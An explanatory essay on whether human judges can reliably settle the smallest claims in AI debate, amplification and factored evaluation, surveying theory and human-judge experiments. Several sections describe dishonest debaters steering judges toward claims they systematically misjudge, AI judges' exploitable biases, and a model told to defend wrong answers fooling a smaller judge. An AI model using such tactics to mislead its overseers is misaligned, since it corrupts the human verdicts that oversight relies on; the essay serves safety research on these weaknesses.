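# Can human judges reliably settle the smallest claims in AI debate and amplification?

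## How debate and amplification end in a claim that a person must judge

Debate and amplification are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot check unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which won. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by putting easier subquestions to copies of an AI system and combining the answers. Researchers proposed both mainly as ways to train AI systems. The system learns from the person's verdict, so it learns the wrong thing when the verdict is wrong. Both methods shrink the question until a person can judge what remains, which is called a leaf claim after the outermost points of a branching tree. Both assume that the person usually judges this claim correctly.

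### Why people cannot check some outputs whole

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced amplification, sorts tasks by who or what can score the result. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale" because nobody can take in enough information to tell whether an action was good, and the outcome may take years to appear.

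Human judges sometimes cannot check an AI's work because there is too much of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take the case of a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, but no developer can afford to have experts read a whole contract for each training example. In other cases the work is too difficult to judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run, and more reading time would help them little. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-generated safety research may also rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate. Splitting the work into pieces deals directly with volume, but it helps with difficulty only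 if the hard part can be split into easy parts.

### Debate follows one disputed path

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner, so one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

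Their running example is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she expects to work, she resigns, and the choice of destination then depends on a claim about passport processing times rather than a comparison of beaches or fares.

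The debate ends when the losing debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It does not end as soon as the judge feels ready to decide, since after the second statement the judge may have been sure of Bali only because they had forgotten the passport. Irving and colleagues treat the losing debater's resignation as the point where the human can judge correctly, but an honest debater would also resign if the judge were wrong and could not be persuaded.

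A single path can stand for the whole tree of possible arguments only because strong opponents choose it, much as one game between two good Go players is evidence of who is better. A mathematical example from the same paper shows more exactly how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until one number is left. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes about twenty halvings, and the judge then checks whether the remaining number is prime.

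The judge's share of the work can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation laid out as a circuit of *s* elementary steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he disputes. The judge then needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of information, which give the location of the disputed step, its value and its two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits. The verdict on the whole computation then depends on the judge's check of that one step.

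### Amplification and factored evaluation draw on many branches

Under amplification, the traveller would ask what each trip would cost, what the weather is like that month, and whether a passport could arrive in time. The passport question splits further into how long the expedited service takes and when the flight leaves. The traveller then weighs the answers, and every question asked contributes to the result.

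Christiano and colleagues write the combined system as Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the AI system whose copies help H. At first X answers at random, so H can settle only the questions H could settle alone. X learns to imitate those simple answers, and with its help H can answer slightly harder questions. X then learns to imitate these answers too, and the process repeats. The system therefore relies on H's judgment to choose subquestions, combine their answers, and answer the simplest questions without help.

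In the paper's experiments, a hand-written program took the place of H on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network. When the program asked one of the simplest questions ("primitive questions" in the paper), it automatically received the correct answer. The results show that a system can learn this way when the answers to primitive questions are correct, but they don't measure how reliably people answer those questions.

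*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related idea from the research organisation Ought, called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Factored evaluation applies this idea to checking a finished argument by giving each step to a person who does not see the other steps. One person would judge whether the expedited service takes two weeks, another whether the flight leaves in four weeks, and a third whether a two-week wait then leaves enough time.

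So a debate puts one leaf before the judge while the other two methods use many, and an error on a leaf has different consequences in each. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure that debate replaces, in which every argument and counterargument is written out and a judge rules at every leaf. That procedure is too long to run, so well-trained debaters are supposed to anticipate the rulings and choose their arguments accordingly. The outcome of a debate therefore depends partly on how the judge would have ruled on claims that never came up, which makes the contrast with the other two methods less sharp.

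It is disputed whether every question can be broken down into claims that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that because human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, there should be a chain of steps that humans can judge, longer than the AI system's own chain by at most a polynomial factor. The post acknowledges that this chain could still be far too long to write out, for instance if the system has learned a shortcut from its entire training data. It also describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that some step is false but neither can find it, so the debate never reaches the claim that would settle it, however good the judge is.

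### The judge as an oracle

Theorists set these difficulties aside by replacing the person with a function. Irving and colleagues write the judge as H: Q → {0,1}, an efficient algorithm that takes a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. Alice wins a debate on question *q* under perfect play if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each of Bob's replies, so that H returns 1 at the end whatever Bob says. Given enough rounds, such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE is thought to be far larger than the class of problems H could settle alone.

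Later papers model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) write it as O: {0,1}^l → {0,1}, a function that takes a question encoded as a string of *l* bits and returns one bit. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the same device and describe it as common to all earlier theoretical work on debate. In their protocol, too, the human judge rules only on the final subclaim.

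In the theory, the oracle O cannot be wrong, because its answers are the only standard of correctness. The right answer to the whole question is whatever a full computation would return if it could consult O at every step. Suppose the judge would say yes to "expedited service takes two weeks" when it really takes six. In the model, a debate that settles on Bali would still count as a success, even though the traveller would miss the flight.

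The 2023 paper also has a version in which the oracle answers each question at random, with a fixed probability of yes for that question. This allows for judges who waver or disagree. Alice must predict how often people would say yes, Bob may challenge her prediction, and the judge samples answers to check whether it is close. The standard is still what people say, so if nine people in ten would accept a false claim, the correct prediction is 0.9.

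It is reasonable to let human judgment settle some of the smallest claims. How much risk a traveller is willing to accept, or how a city should weigh cost against convenience in a new transit system, may have no answer apart from human judgment. But how long a passport takes to process is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

### A person in place of the oracle

A human judge can misread a sentence, lack the knowledge needed to assess a claim, or be misled by a skilled debater. Irving and colleagues acknowledged these problems in 2018. They cited belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and asked whether a debater could get a judge to accept a flawed step by using words the judge does not know. They called the adequacy of human judges an empirical question.

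Buhl and colleagues list good human input as one of the key assumptions of their safety argument, and expect it to be among the hardest to establish. They think random errors should average out over many rounds of training, but systematic errors will not. They also point out that because human time is expensive, a model that imitates human judges would issue most of the verdicts, and it may mispredict what the humans would have said. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also identify human evaluators' biases as a source of systematic error in oversight.

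The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* loosens the oracle model by supposing that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, without anyone knowing which ones. Choosing μ is difficult because the questions that reach a judge at the end of a debate between trained systems may look nothing like the questions people ordinarily answer, and they may cluster in the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on everyday questions would then guarantee little about the judge's accuracy in a debate.

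### Three kinds of leaf claim

What can go wrong also depends on what the judge has to do. An example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) includes all the main cases. One AI system submits a large change to a program and another attacks it. They argue over what a function returns for a certain input, then over a single step that calls a library, a package of ready-made code. The defender appeals to the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one running in production. The judge then looks up the version.

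That debate could have stopped earlier, at a different sort of claim:

- **What a text says or means.** Does the documentation state that the library behaves as the defender claims? The judge must read a passage and interpret it.
- **Whether a step follows.** Given these inputs and this rule, does the function return that value? The judge must reason from premises to a conclusion, and need not know whether the premises are true.
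- **Whether a fact about the world is true.** Which version is running in production? The judge needs access to evidence, or must already know.

The passport dispute divides the same way. The passport office's website may say "two weeks", and that may be soon enough for the flight, but the office may be running a month late.

Some of the claims left to a human judge are harder to settle than a version number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a hypothetical review of research on caffeine and learning, in which one question for human judgment is whether a study contains "clear" methodological flaws. A judge would have to know something about experimental design, read what the researchers did, and decide whether their conclusion follows. Two careful judges could also disagree about which flaws are "clear".

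### What experiments on debate measure

A judge can make two kinds of error on a leaf claim. Accepting that the service takes two weeks when it takes six is a false acceptance, and rejecting that claim when it is true is a false rejection. A single accuracy figure can hide which kind a judge makes. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a judge who accepts all 100 is right 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the false ones.

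Most experiments do not report either rate for leaf claims. They measure whether the judge chose the right answer to the whole question. To show what an opponent adds, they often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may question the expert. Experimenters have often lacked debaters who reason much better than the judge, so many use an information gap, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues proposed replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more" in this way. The approach suits claims about what a text says, but it may transfer poorly to disputes in which the debaters and the judge have the same documents and the judge cannot follow the reasoning. Buhl and colleagues note that the gains found with an information gap have not so far carried over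 to set-ups with little or no gap.

A judge's accuracy on whole questions does not reveal how often the judge gets leaves wrong. Suppose every debate comes down to one decisive leaf and the judge gets a fifth of these leaves wrong. The judge is then right on 80 per cent of questions. Now suppose only 60 per cent of debates reach a decisive leaf, and the judge gets all of those leaves right and decides the rest of the debates by coin toss. The judge is again right on 80 per cent of questions, but has made no errors on leaves.

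The first debate experiment shows that a judge can reach the wrong verdict even when the smallest claims it accepts are true. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels in all to an image classifier, which acted as judge. Neither program could misstate a pixel, but the classifier still chose the wrong digit on 11.1 per cent of the images.

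## How a wrong answer on one claim affects the final verdict

If an argument fails whenever one of its steps fails, errors in judging its smallest claims accumulate as the argument gets longer. In a debate, they do not accumulate this way, but a debater who wants the wrong verdict can influence which small claim the judge sees.

### When every step must pass

Suppose that an argument has *n* steps, all of them true, and that a different person judges each one. Each person wrongly fails a true step with probability *e*, and one person's mistake has no bearing on another's. If every step must pass, the argument survives with probability

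(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

At an *e* of 0.1, a figure chosen purely for illustration, an argument of four steps survives 66 per cent of the time and one of 20 steps only 12 per cent. Lower error rates help, but long arguments need very low ones:

| Chance of failing a true step | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 81% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

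For a true 20-step argument to pass 90% of the time, judges must wrongly reject no more than about one in 190 true steps.

This kind of strictness does not make the procedure better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Suppose that one of the 20 steps is false and that judges accept a false step a fifth of the time. The flawed argument passes only if its false step is accepted and the other 19 steps also pass, which happens 2.7 per cent of the time. A sound argument passes 12 per cent of the time, making it 4.5 times as likely to pass as the flawed one. Adding steps lowers both pass rates but leaves this ratio unchanged. With only four steps, the sound argument passes 66 per cent of the time and the flawed one 15 per cent.

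Letting an argument pass when a few of its steps fail is no use if the conclusion needs every step, because arguments with a false step will also usually pass. If a 20-step argument can pass with up to four failures, a sound one passes 96 per cent of the time, but one with a single false step still passes 90 per cent of the time.

Allowing failures makes sense only where the conclusion would still hold if some of the supporting claims were false. Li and colleagues build this into their debate rules by making the proposer lose if a few false subclaims could overturn the argument. In their example, a claim is true if most published papers support it. If the proposer says that two-thirds do, the claim can be false only if at least a sixth of all the papers are misreported. If the proposer says that 50 out of 99 do, misreporting a single paper could be enough to make the claim false. The rule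 protects against false subclaims from the proposer, but not against a wrong human ruling on the last subclaim.

### When a debater helps choose the step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. For an input of a million bits, they put it at around 20. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to inspect and be wrong up to a third of the time hardly lowers this number. For a question that depends on all *n* bits of its input, the minimum drops from log₂(*n*) to no lower than log₂(*n*) − 3.

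Debate Query Complexity measures how much a judge must inspect, and its proofs assume the judge is a machine that reads every bit correctly. A person who misread one bit in a hundred would correctly read all 23 bits needed for a million-step computation only 79 per cent of the time.

If chance picked the leaf, a judge who was wrong about 5 per cent of claims would give the wrong verdict in about 5 per cent of debates. But the debaters pick it. Suppose that judges are persistently wrong about 5 per cent of claims, so that the same claims mislead them every time, and that a debater can steer towards any of 100 claims. If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a bad one, the probability that at least one of them is bad is

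1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent,

and on average there will be five. These figures are again illustrations. A hundred claims is not many, since an argument that splits every claim into five, three times over, has 125 leaves. Independence matters more. If all 100 claims drew on one piece of background knowledge, the judges might be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the chance of finding a bad one could be as low as 5 per cent. With independent claims, the persistent error rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent before the chance fell to one in ten.

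To affect the verdict, a bad claim also has to be relevant to the question, and the debater has to find it. How the debater then uses it depends on which side is dishonest.

In the dispute over Alaska and Bali, suppose the expedited passport service really takes six weeks, so Bob is wrong to propose Bali. His argument must contain a false step, but he can choose which one. He can tell the truth about the fares, the weather and the date of the flight, and make only one false claim, that the service takes two weeks, which the judge happens to believe. Because the other steps are true, Alice has to change the judge's mind about this one. She might produce a notice from the passport office about its backlog, or split the claim into two smaller ones, about today's date and the date the office received its oldest open application. If the rules don't allow a further split, or if the judge also misreads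 the notice, she loses even though she is right.

Now suppose that the service does take two weeks and Bob's case for Bali is sound. Alice is now the dishonest debater, and she needs to find a true step that the judge will reject. If the judge is sure that the expedited service does not cover renewals, when in fact it does, Alice can win by disputing Bob's claim that it does.

Bob has more options than the honest Alice had, because he chose the argument. If he foresees the judge's mistake, he can leave renewals out and show that the traveller's old passport is valid until after the trip. Such alternatives are rarer when arguments are longer. With the same 5 per cent of bad claims, an argument of 20 leaves has a 36 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a proposer with five independent arguments to choose from has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one without a bad claim. With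 100 leaves in each argument, the latter chance falls to 3 per cent. An honest proposer therefore does best with short arguments, and has to know the judge's likely mistakes as well as a dishonest opponent does.

An honest challenger cannot take another route in this way, because the proposer has already chosen where to put the only false step. In this set-up, false acceptances are therefore harder to defend against than false rejections.

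### Why an average error rate can mislead

The calculations for a chain of steps and for a debate are based on different kinds of error. A random error happens by chance, for instance through a lapse of attention, and another judge, or the same judge on another day, would probably not repeat it. A shared error is one that most judges make on the same claim, because they hold the same false belief or the wording misleads them.

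Two groups of judges with the same average error rate can differ greatly in how easily an opponent can exploit them. In one group, each judge has a 5 per cent chance of getting any claim wrong. In the other, the judges are all right about 95 per cent of claims and all wrong about the other 5 per cent. Both groups score 95 per cent on a test of randomly chosen claims, but an opponent who can choose the claim wins 5 per cent of the time before a judge from the first group and nearly always before one from the second. Voting would reduce errors only in the first group, because the judges in the second all make the same mistakes. A test can also miss the claims judges most often get wrong if nobody thought to include them.

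An AI judge's average performance can hide its mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, write that language models agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position on the page, their length, or because the judging model wrote them. A system that wanted its answer accepted could exploit any of these biases, so they do not count a success rate averaged over people or tasks as evidence that a judge will be reliable against an adversary. The adversary need not lie during the check, since it might give accurate information in a form that makes the check harder.

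Their own simulations, which involved no humans, show how much an error rate can differ between sets of questions. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered questions and defended its answers, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged them and decided whether to accept. On the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the smaller model accepted 15 per cent of the wrong first answers and 67 per cent of the right ones without any change. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong answers and 25 per cent of the right ones. Its approval was therefore no evidence that an answer was right on the second set, even though the first result suggested it would be.

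Zhang and colleagues also told the larger model to defend an answer it knew was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, it fooled the smaller model acting as judge in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told it that the judge was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, it succeeded in 18 cases, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are for two particular instructions, and a system trained to mislead the judge could succeed more often.

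### How many checks are enough

Drawing the claim at random prevents a dishonest system from choosing it. Zhang and colleagues work out the drawbacks of this when the human checker is fallible. In their setup, one AI system defends one claim, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. In their example, an AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no clashes. Before the discussion starts, the organiser lists every requirement, for instance that a room is free at a certain hour or that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random, compares the entries for each one with the original records, and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

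The calculation needs two numbers. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check which the person carries out correctly. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule violates one of them, a random draw misses it 99 times in 100, so *q* is 0.99. The other number, *c*, is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes a check by a real person:

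*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

This allows for the worst case, in which every check that the person mishandles ends in a pass. The chance that a false claim passes *n* checks of the same quality is at most *q̄*ⁿ. The organiser accepts the claim once this bound has fallen to a level δ fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the AI system follows.

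A true claim has to pass all of those checks, and it does so with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ, where *a* is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI system supplies what a check requires. If the system always does and *c* = 1 − *e*, this becomes (1 − *e*)ⁿ, the earlier formula for a chain of steps. A review is (δ, γ)-certified if these limits guarantee that it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and rejects a true one with probability at most γ.

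More checks reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, so a review can be too short or too long. In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 0.2, the AI system always answers adequately, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5 per cent and falls by a tenth of a percentage point with each check. Any review of two to 11 checks then meets targets of 10 per cent for false acceptance and 20 per cent for false rejection.

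For the conference schedule, no number of checks both keeps false acceptance low and reliably accepts a true claim. With 100 requirements, a reviewer who carries out nine checks in ten correctly, and a target of 5 per cent for false acceptance, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a schedule without clashes passes them all is practically zero. The organiser needs so many because a single clash among the 100 requirements makes the claim false, and a random draw seldom finds it. If a quarter of the draws from a false claim always landed on a false part, as in the example of the published papers, 12 passed checks would be enough by the same formula. Even then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be only 28 per cent.

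A debater who knows where the clash is could point straight to it, which is the main advantage of debate over random checks. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser follow up suspicions raised in the discussion, as long as some checks remain random. Only the random checks count as guaranteed evidence, because the AI system may have planted the suspicions. If a fifth of the checks are random, the number of passes the schedule needs rises from 332 to 1,663.

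Splitting a large check into small ones does not automatically make a review more reliable. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a claimed product of two matrices, which here are tables of numbers with 20 rows and 20 columns. In the first, the reviewer redoes the whole multiplication, which exposes any error if done correctly. They assume the reviewer gets it right 93.8 per cent of the time. The second is a quick test, devised by the mathematician Rusins Freivalds, that multiplies the tables by a random column of zeros and ones. It takes far less arithmetic, but a wrong product can pass half the time. They assume the reviewer carries out each quick test correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

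| Review | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least | Meets targets of 5% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The number of quick tests has to be five, because with four the chance of accepting a false product can be as high as 6.5 per cent, and with six the guaranteed chance of accepting a true product drops below 90 per cent.

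A reviewer who makes five small checks with the effort available for one large check has less effort for each, and a true claim has five chances to fail instead of one. Each small check must therefore be 98.9 per cent reliable in this example, while the large one would need to be only 95 per cent reliable. The small checks are better only if they demand so much less attention that people can reach that level with less effort per check. When Zhang and colleagues halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, that check meets both targets too. More expertise can have the same effect, because an expert can handle a heavier load at once. The loads are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested whether people can perform such checks this reliably.

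The lower limit *c* must also hold for every check that may come up and every answer the AI system may give. If reviewers always misread one particular requirement, then for that requirement *c* is zero, *q̄* is 1, and a pass is no evidence, so a schedule that clashes only there will pass every time. The certificate therefore remains valid despite random lapses, but a single shared error on anything the check may cover voids it. A convincing value for *c* may also be hard to find, because judgments of single steps varied widely in the factored-evaluation experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite.

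### When the debaters learn from wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict given during training can also affect answers to later questions. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers.

The paper describes training as a long series of rounds. In each round, one debater predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question, both debaters present arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. A mistake is a prediction that differs from the true answer. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer. At the start, they know a set of possible judges that includes this one, but not how this one responds to arguments. The two debaters cooperate here, so the damage does not come from a dishonest debater.

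The "debate learning dimension", *d*, measures how hard it is to learn from a given set of judges. It is the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee when every verdict is correct and the learner makes no random choices. If *d* is 10, such a learner can avoid ever making more than ten mistakes, however long training lasts, but it can't guarantee nine or fewer.

Lechner and colleagues then let *k* of the verdicts be wrong. For some sets of judges, every learner makes a number of mistakes on the order of *d* × *k*. For any set of judges, some strategy with random choices makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, so the number never has to exceed that order. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly than *k*. Over a long period, that learner's error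 rate approaches the share of wrong labels, while a learner that depends on debate verdicts may never get that close.

The proof uses a simple case in which the same question keeps coming up and the debaters have 4*d* possible arguments. The judge will say yes to exactly one of these arguments if the answer is yes, and to none if it is no. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need 2*d* rounds to try them all. By alternating between predicting yes and no, they make only *d* mistakes in those rounds, and afterwards they know the answer.

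If the judge wrongly rejects the one good argument the first *k* times it appears, a single rejection no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to try each one more than *k* times to be sure. For *d* = 10 and *k* = 5, they should expect about 50 mistakes or more, compared with ten if every verdict were correct. The five errors do so much harm because they all fall on the one argument that would have settled the matter. A shared error among human judges could have this effect, because a system in training has little reason to keep offering the best evidence for a true answer if people reliably disbelieve it.

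This worst case was built for the proof and is not an estimate of how many mistakes a real group of judges would cause. Lechner and colleagues also give an example in which the wrong verdicts come at random times. When the judge works properly, it sides with the truth for three out of four possible exchanges of arguments, and the debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average. But if the judge gives the wrong answer in a randomly chosen third of the rounds, whatever the arguments are, the verdict favours the truth exactly half the time. The debaters then learn nothing from it, and half of their predictions are wrong for as long as the training continues. Although the errors come at random times, they always favour the wrong answer, so they do not cancel out.

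## Judging from quoted passages

The calculations above assume error rates, but some experiments have measured how well people judge debates about the content of a text. The main design uses an information gap, in which only the debaters can read the text, a short story. They disagree about something in the story and quote from it to support their answers. Claims like these should be among the easiest for a person to judge, because the evidence is a few sentences that take no special knowledge to read.

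### What a certified quote settles

A debater who knows that the judge cannot see the story could invent passages, so experimenters use software to confirm that each quote is in the text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, highlighted confirmed quotes in yellow and listed them in the order they appear in the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI models as debaters. Their program removed punctuation and capital letters from the quote and the story, looked for an exact match, and marked the quote as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes. Because the program ignored punctuation, it would have verified a quote that turned a question into a statement by changing only the punctuation.

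Khan and colleagues expect that any useful form of debate will need evidence the judge can trust in this way. Without the check, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up an alternative story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Even with the check, a genuine quote can mislead, because the judge still has to work out who is speaking, whether the speaker means it, what happens before and after, and whether the passage bears on the question. In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, about the spy story *The Cool War*, the judge had to decide why a Russian agent named Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," which sounds like a statement of his motive.

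The other debater quoted later passages. In these, Pashkov leaves the invoice for the Cubans' ammunition in a stolen car because he wants scapegoats for a plan of his own. The Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge gave this debater's answer, which was correct, a 30 per cent chance after the first round and 99 per cent at the end, having noticed that the passages came after the sale and that the opponent had not disputed them. On the same question, a lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer used the same line and misled a different judge.

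### How accurate judges are when they see only quotes

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got right. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that careful readers had most often picked as the best decoy. The stories were old science fiction, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. In 91 per cent of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

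Nineteen people took part, each as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of legal argument. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes. A consultant had twice as much space, so that the judge saw about as much material per round as in a debate.

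After every round, the judge could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer, and chose whether to go on. A judge who ended with probability *p* on the correct answer, having continued *t* times, scored

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who stopped immediately at 50 per cent would score −1, while one who was 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer would score about −6.6. Judges therefore did best if they reported what they believed and stopped when they were unlikely to learn much from another round.

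| Who argued | Correct verdicts in debate | Correct verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human arguers, the difference between debate and consultancy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also didn't assign sessions to the two conditions at random. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, with a somewhat different mix of people. Allowing for differences between judges raised *p* to 0.049.

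Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a gap of this size. They recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. These judges' 953 verdicts on 47 QuALITY questions were right 88 per cent of the time in debates and 78 per cent in consultancies. In a separate test on 24 questions, judges who saw no arguments or quotes were right 60 per cent of the time.

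The lack of a difference between debate and consultancy in the table's GPT-4 results is a historical finding about weak debaters. In mid-2023, GPT-4 filled about a quarter of the space allowed for quotes, against almost three-quarters for people, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was so unconvincing as a dishonest consultant that judges were right more often with it (87 per cent) than with an honest GPT-4 consultant (74 per cent). Within months, Khan and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 drafts of each argument and used the draft that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Human judges reached the 88 per cent reported above with these debaters.

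Judges in the human debates could not have scored 100 per cent, because some of the official answers were doubtful. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called about 10 per cent of the answers arguable and said 3 per cent were more wrong than right. Assuming judges had an even chance of being marked right on arguable answers, the experimenters estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 per cent, 8.5 points above what judges achieved.

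Some judges did much better than others. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90 per cent. Chance may account for part of this spread, since the 19 judges averaged only about eight debates each, 154 in total.

Judges' confidence was an imperfect guide to their accuracy. When judges in the human debates were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, tended to be underconfident. In debates where they could not ask questions, they were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and were right on 94 per cent of those.

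### Whether the judge or the debater made the mistake

A judge can reach a wrong verdict without misreading a quote. Both research teams tagged the causes of the wrong verdicts, often with several tags per session. Their categories do not match exactly, but the main ones are close enough to compare.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
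| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 4% | 14% |

In both studies, the most common cause was a failure by the honest debater. Often the story contained a passage that would have proved the answer or refuted the opponent, and the honest debater did not quote it.

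Judges also erred by stopping too early, which Michael and colleagues found in 33 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 25 per cent, the judge decided after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. In the remaining 8 per cent, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Requiring an extra round would easily prevent both errors. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, so their judges could not make either error.

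The cause closest to an error on a leaf claim is the judge's failure to notice or understand what was in front of them. This contributed to a wrong verdict in about 6 per cent of all the human debates in the first study and about 3 per cent of the debates in the second. Each figure is the rate of wrong verdicts multiplied by the proportion of them tagged with this cause, and both rest on few cases, about nine debates in the first study. They also leave out misreadings that did not lead to a wrong verdict. The researchers knew the right answer when they assigned the tags, so an argument may have looked clearer to them than it did to the judge.

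In consultancies, by contrast, judges often failed because they could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong in the first study and 74 per cent in the second. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. They quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that contradicted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

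Judges in these consultancies saw more of the story's genuine text than judges in debates did, an average of 5.8 per cent compared with 3.5 per cent, because human consultants quoted more per round and the sessions lasted longer. They still reached worse verdicts, because one side had chosen all the quotes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that one-sided argument had a similar effect on judgements of claims about COVID-19. Among judges who began with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent after a consultancy and rose from 64 to 71 per cent after a debate.

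In factored evaluation and amplification, a person may judge a leaf with no opponent present. If they see only a claim and one supporting quote, they are in much the same position as a judge facing a consultant. They may correctly report that the quote supports the claim without learning that the next page contradicts that claim.

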